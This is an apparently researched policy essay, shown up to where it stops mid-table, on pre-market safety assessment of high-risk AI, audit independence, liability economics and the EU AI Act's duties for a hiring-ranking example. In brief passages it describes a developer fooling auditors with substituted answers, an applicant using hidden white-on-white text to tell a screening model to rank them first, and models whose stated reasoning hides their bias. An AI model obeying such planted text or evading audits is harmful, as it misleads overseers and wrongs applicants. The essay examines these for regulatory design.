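# Mandatory safety assessment of high-risk AI: who tests, who is liable, and what happens after failure

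## How pre-market assessment works and how it relates to liability

Mandatory safety assessment of AI is a legal duty to check a high-risk AI system before anyone sells it or puts it to use. A system is high-risk if its errors could injure people or unfairly deprive them of a job, a loan, medical care or a welfare benefit. The check, known as a conformity assessment, must show that the system meets its legal requirements. Aircraft and medical devices go through comparable checks. Assessment works alongside liability, the legal rule that whoever caused a harm must pay for it afterwards.

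Suppose a software company licenses a language model from a larger firm, uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells the tool to a supermarket chain. The chain runs thousands of résumés through it each year and interviews the top-ranked applicants. The software company is the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name (American laws say developer). The supermarket chain is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. If the tool marks down women or people over fifty, both firms may fail to notice, and the applicants see only a rejection.

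### Testing, auditing and certification

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, defines these three words differently, though people often use them interchangeably. Testing means determining some characteristic of a thing by a set procedure. For example, a tester might send the ranking tool a thousand pairs of résumés that differ only in the name at the top, and count how often the tool ranks the résumé with the woman's name lower. That count alone doesn't determine whether the tool is good enough.

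An audit compares evidence with requirements set in advance. The evidence may include test results, records and observations of how the company works. Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that the product meets the requirements. If the maker issues the statement itself, ISO/IEC calls it a declaration. The issuer can later suspend or withdraw either statement, and neither is by itself a legal guarantee.

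Even a careful audit can pass a useless product if the requirement it checks is badly chosen. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) ran résumés through eight widely used AI platforms and found that some looked unbiased only because they could not tell candidates apart. A tool that ranks candidates at random treats men and women alike, so an audit that checks only for equal treatment would pass it. Webster wants auditors to check competence as well as bias.

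### Who can do the checking

The maker of an AI system knows the most about it, because it has the design documents, the training data and a record of failures that nobody outside has seen. It also has the most to lose from a bad result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), which proposes outside audits of the companies with the most capable general-purpose models, describes pressure on internal safety teams to narrow a check or sign it off early so that a launch can go ahead. Hiring a consultant does not solve this problem. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a check by a consultant whom the maker controls still counts as the maker's own.

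The supermarket chain that buys the tool knows which jobs it is used for, who applies, and where the personnel manager has set the cut-off. The chain also carries legal risk if its hiring turns out to discriminate. But it lacks information about the product. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviewed research and law on hiring software and found that employers often get a high-level summary when they need detailed documentation. A buyer that has already paid for the tool may also prefer not to examine it closely.

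An outside auditor brings expertise and can compare products across clients. The usual problem is that the audited firm pays the auditor. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades audits by independence. The lowest grades are self-review and review by a second team in the same reporting line. The next is review by a separate organisation paid by the audited firm. The highest is review by an auditor who is appointed and paid by someone else and has enforceable access rights. Most third-party audits of algorithms fall into the grade where the audited firm pays.

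The best evidence on how much that matters comes from factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, polluting plants had to hire and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state regulator on 473 plants. Technicians repeated the auditors' measurements at the same spots and found that, under the ordinary system, 29% of audit reports falsely put a reading below the legal limit. Audits often sold for less than the cost of taking the readings, so some auditors had probably never taken them.

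The researchers changed the arrangement for half the plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool, had technicians recheck a fifth of the readings and, in the second year, tied pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants then polluted less. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at once also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from picking more honest people. Because the researchers made all four changes together, we can't tell which of them caused the improvement. Rechecking is also easier for chimney emissions than for the fairness of an AI system's rankings.

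Even an honest auditor needs enough access to test the system. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits of small programs that sort cases into yes and no. They varied how much of the program's inner workings the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could send and how much computing power the auditor had. One task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the auditing program was reasonably large, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing the inner workings cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

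The order changed when the developer cheated by returning the program's answer to a different query. Inside access then helped most, and an auditor who saw only yes or no did no better than chance, however many queries it sent. These were toy programs with five input features, so the exact figures will not carry over to a commercial product. Still, a vendor has a fair case for keeping its model closed during an ordinary bias check, provided the auditor has some other reason to believe the answers are real.

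The state is the remaining candidate to assess the product. It can compel a firm to hand over evidence, and it does not depend on the firm for future contracts. (ISO/IEC groups consumer-protection regulators with buyers because they represent users' interests.) But officials seldom know the product as well as its maker does. They are also blamed more for approving a bad tool than for delaying a good one, because the public rarely hears about the delay.

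### Approval before release, liability after harm

A law that requires approval prohibits the sale of a product until someone has checked it, whereas liability law allows the sale but can require compensation if the product later causes harm. Three legal rules about that compensation matter here.

Under strict liability, a firm must compensate people for harm without anyone having to prove that it was careless. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that under negligence, judges and juries would define the standard of care for AI developers case by case.

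In discrimination law, disparate impact is discrimination shown by a rule's unequal and unjustified effect on a protected group, without proof of intent. If the supermarket's tool advances far fewer women than men, the chain may have to show that the ranking picks out better workers, even if nobody meant to exclude women. American guidelines treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign.

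Pre-market approval can prevent harm, which matters most when money cannot repair the damage or when the damage takes years to show. Liability can cover harms that nobody thought to test for. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues for stronger liability on the ground that even sophisticated advance checks cannot reliably anticipate harms that appear only in real use.

### Shavell's argument

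Economists who study how much to rely on safety regulation and how much on liability mostly start from Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984). Shavell identifies four factors that determine the answer: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full for the harm, how likely it is that nobody sues, and what each system costs to run.

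Suppose the maker of the ranking tool could add a safeguard, such as a monthly check of who gets interviews. The safeguard costs 40 and prevents an expected harm of 100 (the size of the harm times its probability), so adding it would leave society 60 better off. But if the courts make the firm pay in only 30% of the cases where it does harm, skipping the safeguard saves the firm 40 and adds only 30 to its expected liability. A firm that considers only its own finances would skip it and gain 10, while the applicants would suffer an expected harm of 100.

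The safeguard would save the firm money only if the chance of having to pay for the harm exceeded 40%. Whether the rule is strict liability or negligence makes little difference here, because a court that weighed cost against benefit would find the firm negligent for not spending 40 to prevent 100 in harm. But the court can do so only in cases that reach it.

The figure can fall to 30% for several reasons. The firm may have too little money to pay victims everything it owes them after they win in court. The harm may be spread so thinly that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. It may also be impossible to trace the harm to its source. The last two problems are especially likely with hiring software, because a rejected applicant may not know that software ranked her, and she lost only a chance at a job. Courts could multiply damages to make up for lawsuits that are never filed, but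 that doesn't help when the firm has run out of money.

Regulation avoids these problems by ordering the firm to install the safeguard, but the regulator then has to know what the safeguard costs and how much harm it would prevent. Suppose there are also four smaller makers whose tools fill few vacancies, so that the same safeguard prevents only 20 of expected harm at each. A regulator who cannot tell the five firms apart has to set one rule for all of them. The safeguard costs 40 and prevents an average of 36 in harm, so the sensible single rule is to leave it optional, and the large maker's 100 of expected harm is not prevented. Somewhat stronger liability would sort the firms correctly. If firms had to pay in half of all cases, the large maker would expect to pay 50 and would buy the safeguard, while the small ones would expect to pay 10 each and would rightly do without it.

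Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) expresses this algebraically. A firm spends x on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, and h is the harm if one happens. The socially optimal level of care minimises x + p(x)h. Under liability, a firm that has assets y and faces a suit with probability q instead minimises x + p(x) · q · min(h, y). It therefore takes too little care whenever suits are uncertain or its assets are less than the harm. More dangerous firms still take more care than safer ones, until the harm exceeds their assets. Under regulation, every firm meets the same standard. The best such standard suits a firm of average risk, so safer firms spend too much on care and more dangerous firms spend too little.

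In Shavell's example, possible harm is spread evenly across firms, from $10,000 to $100,000. Under regulation alone, the best standard requires each firm to spend $86.12 on care.

| Firm's assets | Chance of a suit | Better tool, if the law uses only one | Best standard, if the law uses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

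In the first two rows, combining regulation with liability works better than using either alone. The regulator can set a low standard that binds only the least dangerous firms, and the rest exceed it because they fear lawsuits. In the last row, that fear is too weak to make any firm exceed the standard, so liability adds nothing.

Existing law roughly matches the first two rows. Shavell observes that most risky activities face both regulation and liability, that people tend to treat regulatory requirements as a minimum, and that meeting them does not generally protect a firm from being sued. There is a reasonable case for letting approval reduce or even remove liability, because courts make mistakes and a firm that fears being held liable despite its precautions may keep a useful product off the market. Even without immunity, an assessment can help a defendant. Brundage and colleagues argue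 that a credible audit lets a firm show reasonable care with evidence from before the harm.

### Why AI strains both tools

In the basic version of Shavell's model, each firm knows how much harm it could do, which gives liability its advantage over a less informed regulator. This assumption often fails for AI because a system's behaviour depends on where people use it.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models to screen job applicants and told them not to discriminate. The models showed almost no bias in simple tests. When the prompts included details that a real employer would supply, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10%, the models favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, with gaps of up to 12% in interview rates. Their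 written reasoning showed no sign of this bias. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models favoured women when reading Japanese-style résumés, despite an instruction to ignore gender.

Newer models may score differently, but pre-market tests would still have the same problem. The software company can test its tool honestly, find no discrimination, and still sell the supermarket chain a product that discriminates once the chain types in its own job description. The maker, the regulator and the court would then have to learn from the deployer how large the harm is, and the deployer may not be measuring it.

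AI systems also change after release. The software company retrains the ranking model, the chain moves its cut-off, and the firm that supplies the underlying language model may swap in a new version without telling either of them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so a regulator has to decide which changes need a fresh assessment. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) explains that the EU's AI Act calls for one after a "substantial" change. Updates also complicate court cases, because the version that rejected the applicant may no longer be running anywhere by the time of the trial.

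When several firms supply parts of a system, an applicant who wants to sue also has a lower chance of finding the right defendant, which is the q in Shavell's formula. Sharma and Molamohammadi give the example of a program that extracts facts from résumés and shows no bias by itself, but contributes to discrimination once somebody connects it to a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off. Each supplier can believe, with some justification, that its own part complies. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that no single firm could see enough to audit the whole system, even if all of them cooperated.

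Shared components can also multiply the harm. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* cites research showing that when several decision-makers use the same model, people rejected by one tend to be rejected by all. If the supermarket's tool wrongly marks down an applicant, every other employer whose supplier licensed the same language model may reject them too, and each employer would see only its own rejection.

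## The EU AI Act: how a high-risk system reaches the market

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It follows the pattern of EU product safety law, which covers goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Legislators set broad requirements, technical standards supply the detail, and makers must show that their products comply before selling them. The Act bans a few uses of AI and leaves most others alone. Its longest list of duties applies to high-risk AI systems, which need a conformity assessment before they go on the market.

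Those duties do not bind anyone yet. Most were to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the regulation in full. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws. The software company that makes the ranking tool therefore has about a year to prepare.

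### Two routes into the high-risk class

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by one of the safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale. For example, software that stops a lift door from closing on a passenger is a safety component, and software that looks for tumours in medical scans can be a product in its own right.

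The 2026 regulation narrowed the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient, such as a program that decides where an empty lift should wait, would not count. The provider determines the intended purpose, so some firms might be tempted to describe a safety feature as a convenience. But under Article 6(1b), a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The regulation also excludes products that need an outside assessment only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference.

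Machinery is now almost entirely outside this route. Annex I has two sections, and the Act's requirements apply directly only to products in the first. The 2026 regulation moved machinery to the second, where the AI requirements have to be set through each industry's own law. The Commission, the EU's executive, must now write them into the Machinery Regulation so that they apply by 2 August 2028. They must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, so a maker of industrial robots should face similar demands under a different law.

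Article 6(2) covers high-risk uses, which Annex III groups into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The employment entry covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, and the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example.

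A provider can escape this second route through Article 6(3). The system must pose no significant risk of harm, and it must do no more than one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve work that a person has already finished
- flag departures from past decisions for a person to review
- prepare material for somebody else's assessment

A program that converts résumés into a common format might qualify for the exemption. The ranking tool can't, because the exemption never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, such as by predicting their job performance.

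The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasoning before the sale, give that document to the authorities if they ask, and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 regulation kept the registration but removed the field for summarising the provider's grounds. Anyone who looks up a system can still see which condition the provider relied on, but not why the provider thought the system met it. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by February 2026, but they were still a draft in June, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a note by the law firm Arthur Cox.

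### What the provider has to show

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for the system, and Article 17 sets those for its provider. Each requirement calls for a different kind of evidence.

Under Article 9, the provider must manage risks throughout the system's life. It has to identify foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, and record what it did about each. For example, the ranking tool might mark down women, or a busy personnel manager might treat its ranking as a final decision. The provider must also test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance, since it could otherwise choose a threshold that the system had already met.

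Article 10 requires the provider to document where its data came from, how people labelled them, what is missing and what biases they might contain. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. If the software company trained its tool on banks' hiring records, it would have to explain why those records suit supermarket jobs.

To check for ethnic bias, the company also needs to know the ethnicity of the people in its data, and EU privacy law restricts the use of that information. Article 4a, which the 2026 regulation added, lets providers of high-risk systems use it where strictly necessary and where other data would not suffice. They must keep it secure, share it with nobody and delete it afterwards. Deployers may now do the same, but Article 4a does not oblige them to check for bias. Their checks matter because Karvonen and Marks found bias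 that appeared only after they added an employer's own details to the prompt.

Article 11 requires technical documentation that lets an outsider judge whether the system complies. Annex IV lists what it must contain, including a description of the design, signed and dated test reports, and accuracy figures for the groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Smaller firms may use a simplified form.

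Article 12 requires the system to automatically log events that matter for tracing risks and monitoring its operation. If the ranking tool logged the software version along with each ranking, a court could at least find out later which version had rejected an applicant.

Article 13 requires instructions for the deployer. They must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may fail and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups.

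Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that a person can oversee it, which includes understanding its limits, overruling it and switching it off. A screen that shows the personnel manager only the top ten names would make this difficult, because the manager would not see a good candidate in eleventh place. The provider might therefore need to test how managers use the tool as well as how it ranks candidates.

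Article 15 calls for "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the system's life. Robustness and security are practical problems for a tool that reads strangers' documents, because an applicant could use hidden white-on-white text to tell the language model to rank them first. The company should have test results showing how often such tricks work.

Article 17 requires a quality management system, with written procedures for designing, testing and changing the product, handling data and incidents, and assigning responsibility. This provides evidence about how the firm works, which can look excellent even if a particular product is poor.

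The software company can't produce all of this alone, because it licenses its language model from a larger firm. Article 25 requires the two companies to sign an agreement specifying the information, technical access and help that the larger firm will supply. How much the software company gets in practice will depend on its bargaining power, and a small company has little.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

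The Act does not set a number for an "appropriate level of accuracy". Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, identify four choices a provider must make to give the phrase a meaning: which measures to use, how to balance them, what data to test on, and where to set the pass mark. Their main example is software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. One app claims 99.8% accuracy, but melanoma is so rare that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well.

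Hiring has the same difficulty. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the supermarket chain and 50 of them would do the job well. The software company tests two versions of its tool. Version A shortlists 100 people, including 40 of the 50 good applicants. Version B shortlists 30, including 27 of the good applicants.

| | Version A | Version B | Reject everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all decisions that are right) | 93% | 97.4% | 95% |
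| Precision (share of the shortlist that is good) | 40% | 90% | none shortlisted |
| Recall (share of good applicants shortlisted) | 80% | 54% | 0% |

Version B is more accurate than version A, and so is a tool that rejects everyone, but version A has clearly better recall. The supermarket may care most about precision because it wants to save interview time, while a good applicant cares about recall. No statistical rule determines whose interest should come first.

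The company may combine the measures into one score. A common choice is the F-score, which for precision P and recall R is (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R). A higher β gives recall more weight. With β = 1, precision and recall count equally and version B scores higher, at 0.68 to version A's 0.53. With β = 2, version A scores higher, at 0.67 to 0.59. A reader who sees only the final score can't easily tell what the company gave up to get it, so Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting each measure separately.

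Even if the company's test set has the right share of women and the right share of people over fifty, it may include very few women over fifty. If there are only 20 of them and the tool shortlists 10, the true shortlisting rate for this group could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 70%, so the company would learn little about whether the tool treats them fairly.

The pass mark depends on what the system replaces. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that melanoma software should outperform dermatologists if it takes over their check-ups, but need not perform as well if it only supports a family doctor. The ranking tool could be compared with an average recruiter, the best recruiter, or no screening at all, and each comparison would set a different pass mark.

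The law constrains these choices a little. The provider has to name and justify its measures in the technical documentation, so an authority has something to challenge. A technical standard on accuracy is also in preparation. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover procedure, such as how to select and validate a measure, and to leave the difficult judgements to providers. That forecast seems only partly right to me. Narrower standards for single tasks could go further, although even within most fields there is still no agreement on acceptable error rates.

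### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 determines who checks the evidence, and the answer depends on the type of system.

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, credit and welfare | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
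| Biometrics in all other cases | A notified body |
| AI in products with their own safety laws | Whoever the product's own law requires |

The ranking tool belongs in the first row, so the software company does its own assessment. Annex VI sets out three steps. The company verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It examines its technical documentation to see whether the tool meets the requirements. Then it verifies that its design process and post-market monitoring plan match the documentation. Nobody outside the company has to see the technical documentation before the tool goes on sale.

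For biometrics, the choice depends on harmonised standards, the European technical standards that carry a presumption of compliance under Article 40. The presumption applies only to the requirements a standard covers, so a standard on data would not help a provider prove accuracy. A provider must go to a notified body if the standards do not exist or if it has applied only part of them. The Commission can also write substitute rules, called common specifications, which work in much the same way. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority replaces the notified body.

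Under Annex VII, a notified body audits the quality management system and examines the technical documentation, with full access to the training and test data. It can demand more tests, and must run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It can inspect the trained model only when other reasonable means have proved insufficient. That order fits Goyal and colleagues' finding that inside access mattered mainly when the developer cheated. A certificate lasts up to four years for listed uses and five for products, and the notified body carries out periodic audits while it is valid.

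For products, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own law, and that assessment must now include the AI Act's requirements. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. The 2026 regulation confirms that adding AI does not remove this option, but the manufacturer must also have applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

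### From the declaration to the next version

Once the ranking tool has passed, the software company signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the tool's compliance. It must keep the declaration and the technical documentation for ten years. It then adds the CE marking, which can be digital for software. If a notified body took part, its identification number appears next to the marking. If there is no number, the supermarket chain can tell that the company assessed the tool itself.

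Finally, the company registers itself and the tool in the EU database. The entry includes the tool's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the instructions for use and a copy of the declaration, but not the test reports. A rejected applicant could learn from the database that the tool exists and that its maker considers it compliant, but not how often it overlooks people like them.

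The company can now sell the tool, and the supermarket chain takes on its own duties as a deployer. The assessment remains valid until someone makes a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Article 43(4) then requires a new assessment.

Retraining the tool each month on new résumés does not count as a substantial modification if the company described it in the original documentation, along with limits on how far the results may shift. If the supplier of the language model replaces it with a new version that nobody planned for, the company has to work out whether the tool still complies, and will probably need to repeat many of its tests to do so. If the supermarket chain starts using the tool to decide whom to dismiss, it has changed the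 intended purpose, and under Article 25 it becomes the provider and takes on all of a provider's duties.

The provider of a self-assessed system is the first to judge whether a change is substantial, and it has an obvious incentive to decide that it isn't. If the system has an Annex VII certificate, the provider must report relevant changes to the notified body, which decides.

### A trial self-certification

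There is little evidence of how self-assessment will work because the rules are not yet in force. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried something similar in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*. They assessed RIOT, an art installation that reads a viewer's facial expression through a webcam and changes a film's plot in response. They had no harmonised standards to follow, so they used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. They covered reliability and fairness, two of the catalogue's six aspects of a system.

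The original software was no longer maintained, so the team rebuilt it as closely as they could and tested the copy. It chose the right emotion out of four in 54% of cases. But its average confidence in its answers was only 27%, when rating all four emotions equally likely would give 25%, a serious weakness that was not visible from the accuracy figure. The team could not assess fairness because the data did not include the age, sex or race of the people pictured.

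The team then added images, labelled the people in them by demographic group and trained a larger model. Accuracy rose to 68% and average confidence to 79%, but the new test images came from a different mix of sources, so the accuracy figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier one. The team concluded that the system now met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness.

The exercise improved the software by revealing a fault not recorded in the existing documentation and forcing the team to collect data they needed. It is less encouraging about whether self-assessment can be trusted. The team passed the system on reliability because it exceeded a threshold of 60%, but they do not explain why 60% is enough. Accuracy was nearly 70% for white faces and 62% for African-American ones, and they call this gap acceptable without giving a standard for it. For people over seventy,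 accuracy was 46%, well below the threshold. They accepted this because they could find no more images of older people, who were not the installation's main audience.

The team would have had to defend each of those decisions to an independent assessor, who might have accepted them. Autischer and colleagues acknowledge that outside certification would have added validation and that their result does not establish legal compliance. They also lacked time to cover other aspects with a similar level of risk, which a commercial provider could not leave out.

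Emotion recognition counts as biometrics under Annex III, so a provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise, a company selling this system under the Act would need a notified body to assess it, however thorough the company's own assessment was.

### Missing standards and missing assessors

The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the necessary standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that both bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025. By late October 2026 one harmonised standard was available and the rest were still in development.

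That standard is EN 18286, on quality management. The standards bodies adopted it in July 2026, and it became applicable under the Act on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presents it mainly as a way to show compliance with Article 17. The software company can model its procedures on the standard, but the standard does not determine whether the ranking tool's data are representative or its errors tolerable.

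Assessors are scarce too. A national authority must designate each notified body, and many countries have been slow to set up that authority. Member states had until August 2025 to name both it and a market surveillance authority. According to the Future of Life Institute, 9 of the 27 had named both as of 17 June 2026, 12 had made partial progress and 6 had named neither.

There seems to be no published total of the notified bodies these countries have designated under the Act. BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog*, a news item, describes the German testing company DEKRA as the first body accredited to audit high-risk biometric systems. Accreditation confirms that a body is competent, but a national authority still has to designate it before it can issue certificates under the Act. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that designation procedures for its field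 might not begin until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess the products.

The 2026 regulation tries to speed this up. For example, a body that already assesses medical devices can use a single application for both laws where the medical device law provides for one. It needs only one AI designation even if it works under several product laws. Existing notified bodies may also assess the AI in such products before they are designated under the AI Act, if their national authority has already checked certain points, including their independence and expertise. They must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028.

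### The arguments over delay and self-assessment

In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators attributed the postponement to late standards and national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The argument is strong for biometrics. With the standards unfinished, every provider would have needed a notified body, and there might have been hardly any, so a company with a safe product could have had no lawful way to sell it.

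The argument is weaker for the ranking tool. Its maker needs no notified body and can document its data, test for bias and write instructions without waiting for a standard. Standards would reduce the maker's legal uncertainty, but if Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues are right, they will not specify how accurate the tool has to be. Meanwhile, the tool keeps ranking applicants, and according to Shavell's analysis, the threat of lawsuits is a weak substitute for assessment here.

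Delay also increases the number of systems that escape assessment. Under Article 111, a system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a company that sells its first copy of a ranking tool in November 2027 could keep selling identical copies indefinitely. It also gives the company a reason to leave a flawed design unchanged, because a significant improvement would trigger the full set of duties. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

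The Commission had proposed tying the start of the rules to the availability of standards or other support. The final law sets fixed dates instead, which gives companies certainty, but even with the extra time, the rules could again take effect before the standards are ready. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that the Commission was facing criticism in October over the pace of enforcement and the resources given to it.

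Legislators gave a separate justification for self-assessment in recital 125 of the Act. They reasoned that professional certifiers had experience with product safety but that AI systems unrelated to products posed different kinds of risk, so outside assessment of those systems should be limited at first. A certifier who can test a lift may not know how to test a system that ranks job applicants. Self-assessment also lets the provider reassess its system quickly after an update.

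Providers have a conflict of interest when they assess their own systems. RIOT shows how much room there is for generous judgement even when no money is at stake. Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend outside assessment to hiring and the other listed uses. But a notified body chosen and paid by the provider would face much the same incentives as the auditors in Gujarat.

The 2026 regulation includes a partial remedy for one small group of systems. When a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the Act requires an outside assessment, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, becomes responsible for that assessment. The Commission assigns it to a notified body and can take the work away immediately if the body performs badly. The company no longer hires the notified body, but still pays it directly.

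## The EU AI Act after sale: deployers, incidents and withdrawal

Once a high-risk system is in use, the AI Act keeps the provider responsible for the product and for checking that it still complies, while the deployer is responsible for how it uses the product and for reporting problems. Most of these duties start in December 2027, so the example here is set in 2029. The supermarket chain is using a ranking tool that first went on sale in 2028 and is rejecting older applicants.

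### The deployer's duties

The European Commission's online edition of *Article 26* lists the chain's duties. The chain must follow the instructions for use and have people with enough training and authority oversee the tool. Where it controls the input, for example by uploading records of past hires, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, so the record of how an applicant was ranked in January may be gone by August.

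The chain must monitor the tool too, but only "on the basis of the instructions for use", which the software company writes. If the instructions require customers to compare shortlisting rates by age every month, the chain must do so. If they only require customers to watch for crashes and odd results, the chain could arguably comply without learning whom the tool rejects.

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. They must describe who could be affected, how those people might be harmed and what the deployer would do about it, then notify the authority of the results. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems* lists the deployers covered as public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and those that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A public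 hospital that uses the ranking tool to hire nurses would need an assessment, but the supermarket chain would not, even though its applicants face the same risk.

### How a deployer or reseller becomes the provider

Under Article 25, another company takes over the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system, as a staffing agency might when reselling the ranking tool.
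- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, as the chain might by retraining the tool on the résumés of its longest-serving staff.
- It gives a system that was not high-risk a high-risk purpose, as the chain might by using a general chatbot to rank applicants.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. The new provider needs a conformity assessment, but it cannot easily document something it did not build. The 2026 regulation therefore specifies what the original provider must provide: enough technical documentation to assess compliance, an account of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The European Commission's *Article 25* includes the new wording. Trade secrets remain legally protected. An original provider that refuses to cooperate now risks a fine.

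It can opt out, however, by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot maker could do this with a sentence in its terms of use. The chain would then have all the duties of a provider without the documents it needs to fulfil them. This is fair to a company that never designed its chatbot for hiring. But opting out is so easy that I expect most makers of general-purpose systems to do it. The maker of the ranking tool can't opt out, because its product was high-risk from the start.

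Sometimes it is unclear who changed the system. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act*, describes a hospital's triage software during a respiratory disease outbreak. The provider retrains the software for a month and adds new fairness rules, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes without the provider's oversight. The provider insists it is still the same system, but many of the clinicians disagree.

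Under Ferrario's test, software remains the same system if it still performs the same function, under the same requirements and to the same standard. The new fairness rules change the requirements, so the software counts as a new system unless the provider planned for the change. The test helps decide when a new assessment is due, but not whether the provider or the hospital must do it.

### Who has to notice

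Article 72 gives the main monitoring duty to the provider, here the software company. It must actively collect and analyse data on the tool's performance for as long as the tool is in use, following a plan in the tool's technical documentation. The Commission was going to set a binding template for these plans. The 2026 regulation replaced that template with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2027, so that providers could adapt monitoring to their own organisation.

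Suppose the chain receives 10,000 applications a year, 2,000 of them from people over fifty, and the tool shortlists 20% of the younger applicants and 10% of the older ones. In a store with eight older applicants, there is a 43% chance that the tool shortlists none of them. That would happen 17% of the time even if the tool shortlisted both groups at 20%, so the store manager has little reason for alarm. Across the whole chain, the tool shortlists 200 older applicants instead of 400, a gap far too large to be chance, but one that can be seen only if somebody adds up the figures from all the stores.

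Age is easier to check than ethnicity because EU privacy law does not give it the same special protection and most résumés contain clues such as the year someone left school. But the provider has the clearest duty to check, while the chain has the data. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written by a practitioner who helps deployers prepare for the Act, says deployers often believe this work is the vendor's job.

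### Who must tell whom, and by when

Suppose an analyst at the chain does add up the figures, on 1 March 2029. Several duties follow.

| Who | Trigger | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket chain | Reason to think that normal use creates a risk | Suspend use; tell the provider or distributor, and the authority | Without undue delay |
| Supermarket chain | It identifies a serious incident | Tell the provider, then any importer or distributor, and the authority | Immediately |
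| Software company | Reason to think the tool breaches the Act (Article 20) | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it; tell customers | Immediately |
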